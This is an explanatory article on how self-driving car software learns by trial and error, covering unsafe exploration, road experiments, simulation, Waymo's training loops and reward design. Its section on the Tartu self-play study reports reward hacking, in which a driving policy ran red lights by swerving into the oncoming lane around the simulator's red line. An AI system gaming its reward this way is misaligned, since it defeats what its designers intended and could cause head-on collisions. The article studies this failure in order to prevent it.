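# Self-driving cars, unsafe exploration and edge cases

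## What is an unsafe trial action in a self-driving car?

A self-driving car can drive itself, at least in some places and some weather, without anyone on board steering, braking or watching the road. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, opened the first taxi service of this kind in 2020, within a limited area. As of late 2025, no company had built a car that could drive itself everywhere. Much of the software consists of neural networks, which engineers train instead of writing by hand. One way to train them is by trial and error. The software takes an action and gets a score for the result, and the training procedure uses that score to adjust the network.

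Trial and error only works if some actions have uncertain results, because a system learns little from a result it could already predict. In a car, some of those actions injure people, and nobody can undo a collision. Here, a trial action is one that a system takes without good grounds to expect its result, whether in training or in ordinary service. Most trial actions turn out fine, and explaining what makes one unsafe requires a few definitions, starting with who or what is driving.

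### Driver assistance, driverless operation and the operational design domain

Much of the vocabulary comes from SAE International, an association of engineers that publishes voluntary vehicle standards. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines an automated driving system (ADS) as the hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis, even if only under particular conditions. According to ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, the driving task covers "real-time operational and tactical functions" but not strategic ones. It therefore includes steering, braking and deciding when to change lanes, but not choosing the destination.

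The SAE scale runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5, and the important boundary here is between Levels 2 and 3. The September 2026 edition (SAE, 2026) describes Levels 1 and 2 as driver support, meaning that the system handles steering, speed or both while the driver must supervise continually and intervene when needed. Systems at Level 3 and above count as automated driving. A Level 3 system still needs a person to take over after an alert or an evident malfunction. A Level 4 system, the kind a driverless taxi needs, works under defined conditions and can keep the risk down without a human driving. Because the levels describe roles, a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on is still the driver.

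With a driver-assistance system, a human driver is supposed to catch a bad trial action, but may fail to. A driverless taxi will carry out a bad action unless other software stops it.

The "defined conditions" are called the operational design domain. A proposed UN text in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* defines this as the conditions under which an ADS feature is designed to operate. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), lists what a description of the domain must cover under draft UN rules, including the area, types of road, speed limits, weather, light and traffic. A company might design its taxi for the surface streets of one city, up to 70 km/h, by day and night, but never in snow. Strange events can still happen when all of these conditions are met, such as a loose horse on a dry street at noon with a 40 km/h limit.

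### Learning by trial

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains software by letting it act and rewarding or penalising the results. The state is the situation at a given moment, such as the car's speed and the positions of everyone nearby. The action is what the software does next, such as steering or braking. The reward is a number that scores the result, perhaps a small plus for progress along the route and a large minus for hitting something. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the car observes into an action. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time.

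Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) formalise this in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*. If $x_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $u_t$ is the action, the next state is $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$. The aim is a policy that maximises the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r(x_t, u_t)$, where $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The learner does not have $f$, so it has to learn the results of actions by trying them.

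Those tries are called exploration. A policy that always picks the action it currently rates highest may never find a better one, so the training procedure makes it deviate now and then. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a list of research problems about accidents in machine learning, gives the standard modern statement of the danger. It defines safe exploration as the problem of ensuring that exploratory actions don't have negative or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploring. Its running example is a cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The paper notes that common exploration methods don't distinguish between these two kinds of action. Epsilon-greedy picks an action at random some fixed fraction of the time. R-max treats unexplored actions optimistically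 until it has evidence about them, which would give a car that had never crossed the centre line a reason to cross it.

Because the 2016 wording uses "outweigh", it might allow a small enough chance of a collision if the lesson were valuable enough. Yang and colleagues do not allow this trade. They require every state to satisfy a constraint, $h(x_t) \le 0$, at every step, under every intermediate policy as well as the final one. For a car, $h$ could be positive whenever the car touches something. A learner that crashes during training would then violate the constraint, even if it ends up driving perfectly.

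They acknowledge that the strict version makes safe exploration almost impossible without prior knowledge of the environment, because the only way to find out that an action is unsafe would be to take it. Amodei and colleagues are less worried about this because they think a little prior knowledge often helps a lot. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

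Avoiding collisions one step at a time is not enough, either. A car travelling at 50 km/h, ten metres from a stalled lorry and with no room to swerve, has not hit anything, so it still satisfies a no-collision constraint. But even if it brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 12 metres to stop and will hit the lorry at roughly 20 km/h. The unsafe action came earlier, when the car still had room to stop. Yang and colleagues therefore judge a state and an action together, and count the pair as safe only if some way of continuing keeps every later state within the constraint. They also assume that the learner cannot end the experiment just before something goes wrong. This assumption fits driving well, because stopping suddenly on a motorway can itself cause a collision.

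An unsafe trial action is one that may leave the car unable to avoid a collision, where "may" covers every result the developers have no grounds to exclude. Taken literally, this definition would forbid ordinary driving, because a pedestrian might always step off the kerb. The mathematics in the 2026 paper avoids this problem by assuming a deterministic world, in which each action in a given state has exactly one result. The experiments that achieved zero violations used classic control tasks, which are much simpler than traffic. For a street, developers have to set some limit on the probability of harm, and the dispute is then about what the limit should be and how anyone would know that the car stays under it.

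### One random action every ten seconds

A small calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose a policy acts ten times a second and picks 1% of its actions at random. An hour holds 36,000 actions, so 360 of them are random, one every ten seconds on average. (The spacing is irregular: any particular ten-second stretch has about a 63% chance of containing at least one.)

In an Atari video game this is harmless. Amodei and colleagues point out that the consequences can only be so bad, since the player loses some score or runs into an enemy and takes some damage. The game then restarts, so researchers can run it overnight and discard the losses.

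On a street, most of the 360 random actions an hour would probably pass without incident too. At 50 km/h a car covers about 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, and if it brakes needlessly for that long, the next action corrects it. But the actions are chosen at random, regardless of what is next to the car. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a thousand comes when a cyclist is alongside or a child is at the kerb and a wrong input leaves no time for a correction. One car would then produce such a moment about every 2.8 hours, and a hundred cars would produce 36 an hour.

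Lowering the rate of random actions has limited benefit because it also reduces what the car can learn. At 0.01%, the car takes only 3.6 random actions an hour, and the learner gets a hundredth of the experience it was exploring for. Isolated random actions also teach little, because a tenth of a second of steering followed by a correction reveals almost nothing about how a lane change would have gone. More sophisticated strategies follow an unfamiliar course of action for longer. Amodei and colleagues thought these could do even more harm, since a bad plan carried out coherently may be more insidious than random actions.

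### Where trials happen

Training is the obvious place for trial actions, but it need not involve a real car. Yang and colleagues distinguish two approaches. Developers can train a policy in a simulator or on recorded data before deploying it, in which case its failures during training hurt nobody and safe exploration is unnecessary. Or the policy can learn while it operates in the real environment, which makes safe exploration essential. They argue that robotics and autonomous driving often need the real environment because perfect simulators are rarely available. Amodei and colleagues made a similar guess ten years earlier, that some real-world exploration would "probably always" be necessary. These arguments are about what learning requires and don't show whether car companies in fact train on real cars.

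A trial can also occur long after training, when a finished system meets an unfamiliar situation. Its policy may be fixed by then, with no random choices. But if nothing like the present scene appeared in its training or testing, its next action is still a trial, because nobody has good grounds to expect a particular result. Amodei and colleagues call this problem distributional shift and treat it separately from exploration. The system learned from one distribution of situations, $p_0$, and now has to work on a different one, $p^*$. They want it to perform well often, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act conservatively or ask a human.

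Detection is the harder part. Speech recognisers trained on clean recordings have done very poorly on noisy ones while reporting high confidence in their mistakes. A safety check that relies on a trained network, such as one that judges whether the road ahead is clear, can also fail without warning. *Safety and Security of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, a University of Waterloo thesis, describes an attack that distorts a learned policy's estimate of how safe its situation is, so that the policy acts with unwarranted confidence in hazardous conditions. The attack significantly impaired the policy's performance in an adaptive cruise control task. The thesis notes that natural disturbances can destabilise learned policies as well. During training, developers can at least log which actions were experiments, but in service the software may report the same confidence in an unfamiliar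 scene as on an empty street.

Releasing new software can also be an unsafe trial action, because each release puts a changed policy on public roads. Even after thorough testing, the new version first meets real traffic at full scale in its first days of service. A thousand cars driving ten hours a day accumulate 10,000 hours on the first day, so a fault that occurs once in 10,000 hours of driving will, on average, occur once that day. Draft UN guidance on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, recommends that developers validate and assess AI systems before deployment, and that software updates should not significantly modify certified functions without renewed certification. The word "significantly" leaves room for judgement, and retraining a neural network can change its behaviour in scenes where nobody thought to compare the old and new versions.

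Edge cases connect training, service and release. An edge case is a situation that is rare, or missing from the system's preparation, and that the system may handle badly. For example, a fire hose might lie across a residential street while a firefighter further on waves at the traffic. If no simulated street contained a hose, the policy never tried driving over one in training, and more simulated hours on the same streets would not change that. When a car in service comes upon the hose, whatever it does is a trial. Driving on might cut off the water, and stopping might block the next fire engine. Now suppose the developers respond to passengers' complaints about needless braking by retraining the network to brake less for thin, flat objects such as strips of cardboard. The new version might drive over hoses that the old one stopped for, although nobody at the company decided that it should.

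The operational design domain gives little protection here, because the hose may lie on an approved street, in approved weather, under an approved speed limit. A hard-coded rule helps only if somebody thought of hoses. Amodei and colleagues make this point about robot helicopters: an override that makes the machine climb whenever it is too close to the ground works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. Streets offer a longer list. (An edge case is also relative to the system. Once a company has trained and tested its software on hoses, and the software handles them well, hoses stop being an edge case for that software, though they are as rare on the road as before.)

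A company could respond by forbidding its cars to learn while they drive. It would fix the network before release and remove every random choice, which would eliminate the 360 random actions an hour. This would not help the car in front of the hose, since a fixed network can be just as unprepared as a changing one, and the next release would still bring untested changes. Learning would also continue, but more slowly and through people. The developers would study what happened at the hose, retrain the network and send out a new version, perhaps weeks later, while the rest of the fleet kept driving with the old one.

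## Do self-driving cars learn by trial and error on real roads?

Researchers have let cars learn by trial and error on real roads, but only in small experiments with a person ready to take the wheel. Companies mostly describe other methods. Waymo, which reports more than 200 million driverless miles, says its software learns by trial and error in simulation, while its cars on the street supply recordings for later training. The road experiments show fairly clearly why a company would prefer this approach.

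### A car that learned on 250 metres of private road

*Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) describes what the team believed was the first real car to learn driving by reinforcement learning with neural networks. The car was a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric vehicle weighing 500 kg, with one camera on its roof. It had to stay in its lane along 250 metres of private road. The network received the camera picture, the speed and the steering angle, and it set a new steering angle and a target speed. A safety driver could take over at any moment using the steering wheel or pedals. When that happened, or when the car exceeded 10 km/h, the attempt (an "episode") ended and the driver returned the car to the middle of the road.

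The reward was the car's forward speed, so the total grew with the distance covered before the driver stepped in. Nobody gave the network a map or told it where the lane was. A second network, the critic, learned to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Training pushed its estimates towards

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, \pi(s_{t+1})),$$

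where $\pi$ is the policy. Each estimate therefore rests on the reward just received plus the estimate for the next moment. The policy then shifted towards actions with higher estimates.

For exploration, the researchers added random noise to the policy's choices:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \theta(\mu - x_t) + \sigma\epsilon_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the noise at step $t$, $\theta$ sets how strongly it returns to its average $\mu$, and $\sigma\epsilon_t$ is a new random amount added at each step. Because each value starts from the previous one, the car tends to drift to one side for a moment instead of twitching. Kendall and colleagues also considered the safety driver when choosing the noise. They explain that noise with a wide range covers more situations, but small, quickly corrected noise is easier for the driver to anticipate.

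After an episode, the onboard computer spent about 25 seconds adjusting the networks. If the episode had ended for some reason other than bad driving, usually because someone else wanted to use the road, the researchers could restore the earlier version of the networks. They had already tuned the method in a simulator, so its first failures happened there.

The results on the 250 metres, taking the best performance of each method, were as follows.

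| Policy | Training | Takeovers in the test | Metres per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | None | 34 | 7.35 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | None | 11 | 22.7 |
| Learning from camera pixels | 35 episodes, 299 m, 37 minutes | 1 | 143.2 |
| Learning from a compressed image | 11 episodes, 196 m, 15 minutes | 0 | No takeovers |

Another network produced the compressed image by reducing each picture to a short list of numbers, from which it learned to rebuild the picture. This gave the policy much less information to process. The straight-ahead policy needed 11 takeovers, which shows that the road required steering. The experiment showed that a car can learn lane-keeping by trial and error within half an hour, which was new in 2018. But there was no traffic, and the car was tested on the same stretch where it trained, so the experiment did not show whether it could have followed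 any other road.

The method would be very hard to extend to city driving. In the pixel version, the car drove 299 metres over 35 episodes, so it failed about every 8.5 metres, and it learned from those failures. At 10 km/h a car moves 2.8 metres in a second, which gives an alert driver time to intervene. At 50 km/h it moves 14 metres in a second, possibly into the opposite lane.

Kendall and colleagues also point out that takeovers become rarer as the car improves, which weakens the training signal. If a much better car needed a takeover once every 10,000 km, collecting another 35 would take 350,000 km of driving, with a person watching throughout. The reward could also teach the car to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as a right turn across traffic in Britain, because avoiding them can let it drive further before a takeover.

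### Takeovers as training data

In the 2018 experiment, a takeover ended the episode, and the computer did not use the driver's correction for training. In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used such corrections to train a vehicle on the campus roads of Tianjin University, among pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. Their method, H-DSAC (human-guided distributional soft actor-critic), has no reward for speed or distance. When an operator takes over, the computer stores the situation, the operator's action and the action the policy had proposed. It assigns a value of +1 to the operator's action and −1 to the policy's. For example, if the policy was about to keep going towards a pedestrian and the operator braked, braking gets +1 in that situation and keeping going gets −1. At ten decisions a second, a three-second takeover yields about thirty such pairs of actions.

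Most of the driving involves no takeover, so the method has to carry these values back to unlabelled moments. It moves the value of each action towards

$$\gamma\,\big(Z(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s')\big),$$

where $Z(s',a')$ is the value at the next step and the second term favours a policy that keeps some randomness. An action that tends to lead towards a takeover ends up with a low value, even if the operator intervened only later. The network stores each value as an average and a spread, which gives it some measure of how uncertain the outcome is.

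The campus training ran for 100,000 steps, or about 2.8 hours at ten steps a second (the paper gives roughly two hours). During the first 10,000 steps the vehicle moved almost at random and the operators took over frequently. By step 40,000 it drove straight, though its speed still wavered. Around step 50,000 the researchers added harder scenes with pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, and the takeover rate jumped before falling again by step 60,000. By step 80,000 the vehicle could finish the training route unaided. It then drove a second route, where it steered around an obstacle, passed a stationary vehicle and crossed a busy junction. Li and colleagues describe these manoeuvres individually but give no success rate for the second route, so the examples are encouraging but don't show how reliably the vehicle drives there.

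The firmer numbers come from a simulator called MetaDrive, where each collision added one to a "safety cost". Three standard reinforcement-learning methods, exploring without human help, reached totals of about 7,400, 7,900 and 45,100 during a million steps of training. H-DSAC's total was 32. These totals overstate H-DSAC's advantage, because it trained for only 50,000 steps and a human supplied the actions in 14,800 of them. But it still had far fewer collisions per thousand steps, about 0.6 against about 7.4 for the standard method with the fewest. In testing, H-DSAC reached the destination in 83% of episodes, against 77% for the best standard method.

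Most of the improvement probably comes from having a human intervene at all. An earlier method that also learned from takeovers had a safety cost of 34 and a success rate of 80%, and repeated runs varied by about as much as the gap between the two methods. Even with a human intervening, training included 32 simulated crashes, which would be intolerable on a real campus.

Someone also has to watch the whole time, a burden Li and colleagues acknowledge. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a way to replace that person with a separately trained expert policy, which intervenes when danger rises. The evaluation used simulation, with 400 recorded traffic scenes for training and 100 for testing. An automatic expert saves labour, but it needs good training of its own, and discovering a gap in that training on a real street would be dangerous.

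### Learning from recordings alone

A developer could avoid the risks of trial and error by training a network on recordings of human driving, which already exist in enormous quantities.

The simplest version is imitation learning, in which the network learns to predict what the recorded driver did. It works well in ordinary traffic, where examples are plentiful, but small errors can compound. A policy that steers slightly too far left soon reaches a position that careful drivers rarely occupy. It has few examples of how to get back from there, so its next error is likely to be larger.

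Offline reinforcement learning also uses a fixed set of recordings, but adds rewards, so training can favour a recorded action that led to a smooth, safe drive over one that led to hard braking. It is weak at judging actions that nobody recorded. On a narrow street, for example, every recorded driver may have stayed within a few degrees of straight ahead. The critic still estimates the value of a sharp swerve, but with no data the estimate is little more than a guess. If the recorded actions are worth 8 and the guess for the swerve happens to be 9, training will push the policy towards the swerve. A learner that could act would try the swerve, hit a parked car and correct the estimate, but an offline learner has no way to discover the error. The error also spreads to the estimates for earlier moments, because each estimate depends on the next one.

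Conservative Q-learning, a well-known remedy, lowers the estimated value of actions that are missing from the recordings. This keeps the policy close to what the recorded drivers did, so it helps little when the right action is one that none of them took.

The MetaDrive comparison tested both approaches on 50,000 steps of human driving. The human demonstrator had reached the destination in 97% of episodes, but the policy trained with conservative Q-learning reached it in only 9%, and the one trained by plain imitation never did. The imitating policy seldom crashed, but its low score suggests that it seldom got far. These results are better evidence about small datasets than about the method, since a car company may have a million times as much driving data.

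A larger test supports this. *World Engine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) started with a policy trained by imitation on a public dataset and compared several ways of improving it. It tested each one on 288 rare, dangerous scenes, rebuilt in a closed-loop simulation where other road users react to the car. A run succeeded if the car went four seconds without colliding or leaving the road. The original policy succeeded in 73.7% of cases. Reinforcement learning on recordings of rare events left the success rate at 73.4%, even though the policy's planned paths scored much better when graded against recordings (59.2, up from 47.1). Letting the policy act in rebuilt scenes raised success to 78.0%, and varying the behaviour of the surrounding traffic raised it to 88.9%.

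The test somewhat favours the last two methods because they trained in the same simulator that graded them. The 88.9% policy also made less progress along its route than the 78.0% one, so some of its advantage may come from caution. Still, training on recordings of the right events was not enough here, and the policy did better once it could act and learn from the consequences.

### Waymo's two loops

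Waymo described its training in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) and *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026). Both are the company's own statements, and neither contains the data an outsider would need to check it. Waymo says it divides the work among the Driver (the software that drives), the Simulator, and the Critic, which grades driving. All three derive from one large model. The Critic is a far broader tool than the critic network in the Twizy.

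Training starts with recorded driving. Waymo says that it used to rely heavily on high-quality recordings of human drivers, and that its cars have now driven far more miles without a driver than those recordings cover. It doesn't explain how its driving software learns from the recordings, but the method is probably some form of imitation. Waymo's largest models are too slow to run in a car, so it trains smaller ones to reproduce what they do.

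Reinforcement learning takes place in the next stage, which Waymo calls the inner loop. The Driver acts in simulated traffic and receives rewards or penalties for the results. Waymo says replayed recordings are not good enough for this, because the surrounding traffic doesn't react to what the car does. If the Driver brakes for a car cutting across three lanes, the vehicles behind it have to brake too, or the Driver will learn from an unrealistic result.

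The outer loop begins on real streets. The Critic goes through the logs of the driverless fleet, which covers millions of miles a week, and flags poor driving. Waymo then generates a better version of what the car should have done and adds it to the training data. Suppose a taxi waits far too long behind a parked delivery van. The Critic flags the delay, the company produces an alternative in which the taxi goes round, and the Driver trains on the alternative. The new version returns to the Simulator for testing, and the Critic checks that the fault has gone. According to Waymo, the update reaches the road only after the company's safety framework confirms the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning risk that society would not accept in the circumstances. (In service, a separate onboard check also examines each path the Driver proposes.)

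Waymo presents the shared model as a strength, and it probably does make the system easier to improve. It could also give the Driver and the Critic the same blind spots. If the shared model misclassifies a fire hose as a shadow, the Driver may roll over it and the Critic may not flag the error. Waymo warns that a Driver without a good Critic risks "grading its own homework", and says that it also uses expert human judgement and feedback from riders and communities. Waymo has not published how often these catch something the Critic missed.

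Waymo's process is very different from the Twizy's. The Twizy changed its own policy on board within half a minute of a mistake, so a bad change showed up on the road in the next episode. Waymo says a mistake in one taxi leads to a new version for the whole fleet, but only after retraining and tests elsewhere. This is slower, but it gives the company a chance to reject a bad change before it reaches any passenger.

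Driving on real roads still matters for learning. Waymo insists that nothing replaces driverless miles, because they reveal "novel situations that humans or simulations might unconsciously smooth over". A taxi's response to one of these situations is an unplanned trial. Waymo also has a commercial reason to stress the value of its mileage. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Waymo published the August post to counter the idea that AI offers a shortcut, and notes that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with a long head start.

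### What other developers disclose

Tesla says it uses reinforcement learning but is less clear about where the learning happens. Its customers' cars run a Level 2 driver-assistance system. The release notes for version 14.3 of that system, reprinted in Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14.3 rolls out with MLIR rewrite, 20% faster reactions* (2026), list an upgraded reinforcement-learning stage. Tesla credits better handling of complicated traffic lights to "hard RL examples sourced from the Tesla fleet". That could easily mean that customers' cars record difficult junctions and Tesla recreates them in a simulator for training. The notes don't establish whether the cars also experiment on real roads.

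Other statements suggest that the trial and error more likely happens in simulation. Ashok Elluswamy, the Tesla vice-president in charge of its driving software, stressed training on human driving in an October 2025 post covered by Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. He also described a simulator in which engineers can test new versions of the software safely. An investors' forum thread, *AI driver learns in simulated environments*, reproduces what appears to be a Tesla statement that its "reality simulator" supports a powerful reinforcement-learning loop. The forum copy is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Elluswamy's post.

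The chief executive of Wayve, a British developer, is Alex Kendall, the lead author of the Twizy experiment. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* (2025) traces the company from that early demonstration to models trained on tens of petabytes of data. The data comes largely from Wayve's chauffeurs and safety drivers, and from delivery vans run by companies such as Asda and Ocado. For events too rare or dangerous to record, such as near-collisions, Wayve generates artificial video. Kendall now talks mainly about learning from other people's driving rather than from a car's own mistakes. The article doesn't cover whether Wayve still uses reinforcement learning, in cars or anywhere else.

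The most detailed account from China is *World Engine*, whose authors include Huawei engineers and one researcher at Nvidia. (It therefore says little about how Nvidia trains its own driving products.) Alongside the public benchmark, the team worked with Huawei's driver-assistance system, which runs in more than a million vehicles. They first trained a policy on about 80,000 hours of recorded driving from over 100 cities. Then they searched the recordings for scenes in which that policy would have crashed or left the road, rebuilt those scenes in simulation, and applied reinforcement learning there. The training objective was

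$$\max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[R - \lambda \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\phi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big],$$

where $R$ is the total reward and the KL term measures how far the new policy $\pi_\phi$ has moved from the original $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty, with a weight of $\lambda$, discourages the policy from forgetting ordinary driving while it practises emergencies. The team also mixed five million clips of common driving with one million generated ones.

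In Huawei's own simulator, the improved policy had 45.5% fewer collisions with vehicles cutting in and, in rare scenes, 15.8% fewer collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. It then drove about 200 km around Shanghai in a development car without a safety takeover, while the original policy needed one. The road result is weak evidence of improvement, because if the true rate were still one takeover per 200 km, and takeovers came at random, a car would have about a 37% chance of driving that far without one.

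## What can go wrong when the trial and error happens in simulation?

A crash in a simulator hurts nobody, so a developer can let a policy crash as often as training requires. But the policy learns how the simulated world works, which may differ from how real streets work. Its score also depends on a reward function, a rule that somebody has to write to set the rewards and penalties. If the simulator leaves out ice, or the reward function has a loophole, the policy may learn a bad habit and repeat it on the road. Longer training doesn't necessarily help, because it also gives the policy more chances to find small flaws in the simulator or the reward function.

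### Learning from copies of itself

A simulated car needs other traffic to practise with. Recorded traffic doesn't react to the car, and traffic that follows hand-written rules reacts in only a few fixed ways. In self-play, copies of the policy drive every vehicle, and a single network learns from what happens to all of them. If one copy pulls out too early and another runs into it, the network learns about both pulling out and braking. *TerraZero* (2026), which describes a newer self-play simulator, calls this an automatic curriculum because the traffic improves as the policy does.

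*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes the most prominent driving example, a simulator called Gigaflow that the team built at Apple. Gigaflow ran 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. In under ten days, on one machine with eight graphics processors, copies of the driving system drove 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving. The team puts the cost at less than $5 per million km, or less than $8,000 for the whole run. The training used no human driving data.

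Identical copies would produce very uniform traffic, so Gigaflow varies them. At the start of each drive, every copy receives its own reward weights, which only it can observe. A copy with a low penalty for collisions drives aggressively, and a few copies will drive against the traffic. Up to 5% of the road users sometimes fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake hard for no reason. The policy therefore can't rely on nearby cars behaving sensibly.

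Most of this driving is uneventful, so the training procedure discards about 80% of it and keeps the moments when an action turned out noticeably better or worse than the critic network had estimated. Some skills still took a long time to appear. The policy needed about 90 million km of driving before it could reliably handle a test in which an obstruction forced several lanes of traffic to merge into one.

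The trained policy averaged more than 3 million simulated km between incidents, counting any collision or departure from the road. For comparison, the paper cites about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers, and one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. But the test conditions were favourable. All 50 road users in each world were copies of the policy set to drive cautiously, so the figure only measures how it drives among cautious copies of itself. The random disturbances to the vehicles were turned off, and the traffic lights followed a normal pattern. Each car also treated itself as slightly larger than it was, for a safety margin. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), published the same month, described the best driving policies trained by reinforcement learning as still far below these human figures.

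Gigaflow also did well on three outside tests, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. CARLA is a simulator with hand-designed hazards, and the other two start from short scenes of recorded traffic. The table also includes a later attempt at the same approach by a team in Tartu, Estonia.

| Test (score out of 100) | Previous best | Gigaflow | Tartu |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three sets of routes | 88.3 | 94.7 | 23 |
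| nuPlan | 92.2 | 93.8 | Not tested |
| Waymax | 94.3 | 99.2 | 96.4 |

The CARLA result is a little less impressive than it looks, because Gigaflow had trained on stretched and mirrored versions of CARLA's maps. On Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The team reviewed them and counted only five as both avoidable and the policy's fault. In the others, a simulated driver caused a collision the policy couldn't avoid, such as by swerving into the car, or the scene began with the car overlapping another road user, typically a pedestrian.

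### A way round the red light

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, August 2026) describes the Tartu attempt. The researchers want to put a self-play policy into a real car in their city, so they trained on a detailed map of its 436 km of lanes. Their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. The better-studied one, which produced the scores in the table, was trained for only 57 simulated years.

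It hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did in CARLA. Its low score came largely from making wrong turns and running red lights and stop signs. The researchers watched recordings of 110 red-light violations to find out why they happened.

About 84% came from a difference in how two simulators define a red-light violation. The training simulator penalised a car only if part of it touched the stop line while the light was red. CARLA, where the policy was tested, also counts a violation if the car has crossed the line but hasn't fully entered the junction when the light turns red.

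The remaining 16%, or about 18 violations, were reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designer did not intend. The training simulator represented a red light as a coloured line across only the lane entering the junction. The policy had learned to run the light by steering into the oncoming lane and around the line.

The reward explains the detour round the red line. In the tests, touching the line brought a penalty of 1 point and reaching the next waypoint on the route earned 0.25, so driving over the line lost more than it gained. Waiting avoided the penalty but delayed the waypoint, and later rewards count for less. Driving round the line avoided both the penalty and the delay. A small penalty for facing the wrong way along a lane was evidently too weak to prevent this. On a real street, the same manoeuvre could cause a head-on collision.

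Sisask and colleagues propose penalising a car for driving through the junction while the light is red, whichever lane it uses. This should close the loophole, but only because somebody watched the recordings and noticed it. The loophole may not fully explain why the cars ran red lights. As far as the Tartu team can tell, Gigaflow modelled its traffic lights in much the same way, yet its policy rarely ran a red light.

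Gigaflow's developers had dealt with a related problem by keeping simulated red lights to 10 seconds or less. Their training multiplied the value of later rewards by 0.999 for every 0.3 seconds of delay. A 10-second wait therefore reduced the value of later rewards by about 3%, so the policy had little to gain by running the light. A two-minute wait would have reduced it by about 33%, which might have made running the light worthwhile. According to Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, the policy still waited at the longer red lights in the outside tests.

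Stop signs caused a different kind of failure in Tartu. The city map didn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, which are far more common there, so the researchers chose not to penalise cars for driving over the lines at these signs. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations they reviewed, the car had nobody to give way to, and in 24% it stopped for another vehicle but in the wrong place. In the other 14%, or about 16 cases, it did not stop and created a dangerous situation.

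A further test suggests that the policy was ignoring the signs. The researchers set up 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a yield line would collide unless one slowed down. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters. When the researchers hid the yield lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one encounter. The copies of the policy had learned to avoid each other in a way that had little to do with the rules of the road, whereas a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

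### The crash rate that a reward accepts

A reward function can be dangerous without any loophole, simply because its collision penalty is too small. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, offer a way to check this. They compare three outcomes: the car completes its trip, it crashes halfway, or it stays parked. If $G$ is the total reward for an outcome, there is some probability of success $p$ at which driving and staying parked score equally:

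$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash}).$$

At that point the car completes $p/(1-p)$ trips for every trip that ends in a crash, and the crashed trip adds half a trip's distance. For a trip of length $d$, the distance driven per crash is therefore

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) d.$$

With every weight at its highest setting, the Tartu reward gives 0.25 points per waypoint. A route has up to eight waypoints, about five seconds apart. At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), that spacing is about 70 metres, so a route with all eight is about 0.56 km long and earns 8 × 0.25 = 2 points. A car that crashes halfway has earned 1 point. The collision penalty grows with speed and is 1 + 0.1 × 13.9, or about 2.4 points, at 50 km/h, so the car's total is −1.4. If a parked car scores 0, driving and parking score the same on average when $0 = 2p - 1.4(1-p)$, where $p$ is the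 chance of completing the route. This gives a $p$ of about 0.41, or 0.7 completed trips per crash. The car then drives (0.7 + 0.5) × 0.56, or about 0.67 km, per crash.

By this measure, driving scores better than staying parked as long as the car covers more than about 670 metres between crashes. Raising that threshold to the American average of 829,000 km per police-reported crash would take a penalty of about 3 million points. The calculation shows how much crash risk progress can outweigh under this reward, for example when the policy can either squeeze past a cyclist or wait behind. It doesn't predict how often the policy will crash, since training still favours fewer crashes. It leaves out some small rewards, such as those for staying in lane. It also ignores what the car could have earned on later trips if it hadn't crashed, so it understates how much reward is lost in a collision.

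Knox and colleagues applied their method to nine published reward functions for self-driving cars. Seven gave a higher score to crashing halfway through a trip than to staying parked. Even the strictest of the nine allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as a rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. These were research projects, and one involved a racing video game, so the numbers don't describe any company's cars. But several of the papers came from leading conferences, and the mistake is easy to make because nobody sees the allowed crash rate unless they calculate it.

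One reason to keep crash penalties small is that the policy crashes constantly early in training, and it may learn to stay parked if every crash subtracts millions of points. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better policy, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value as the driving improves.

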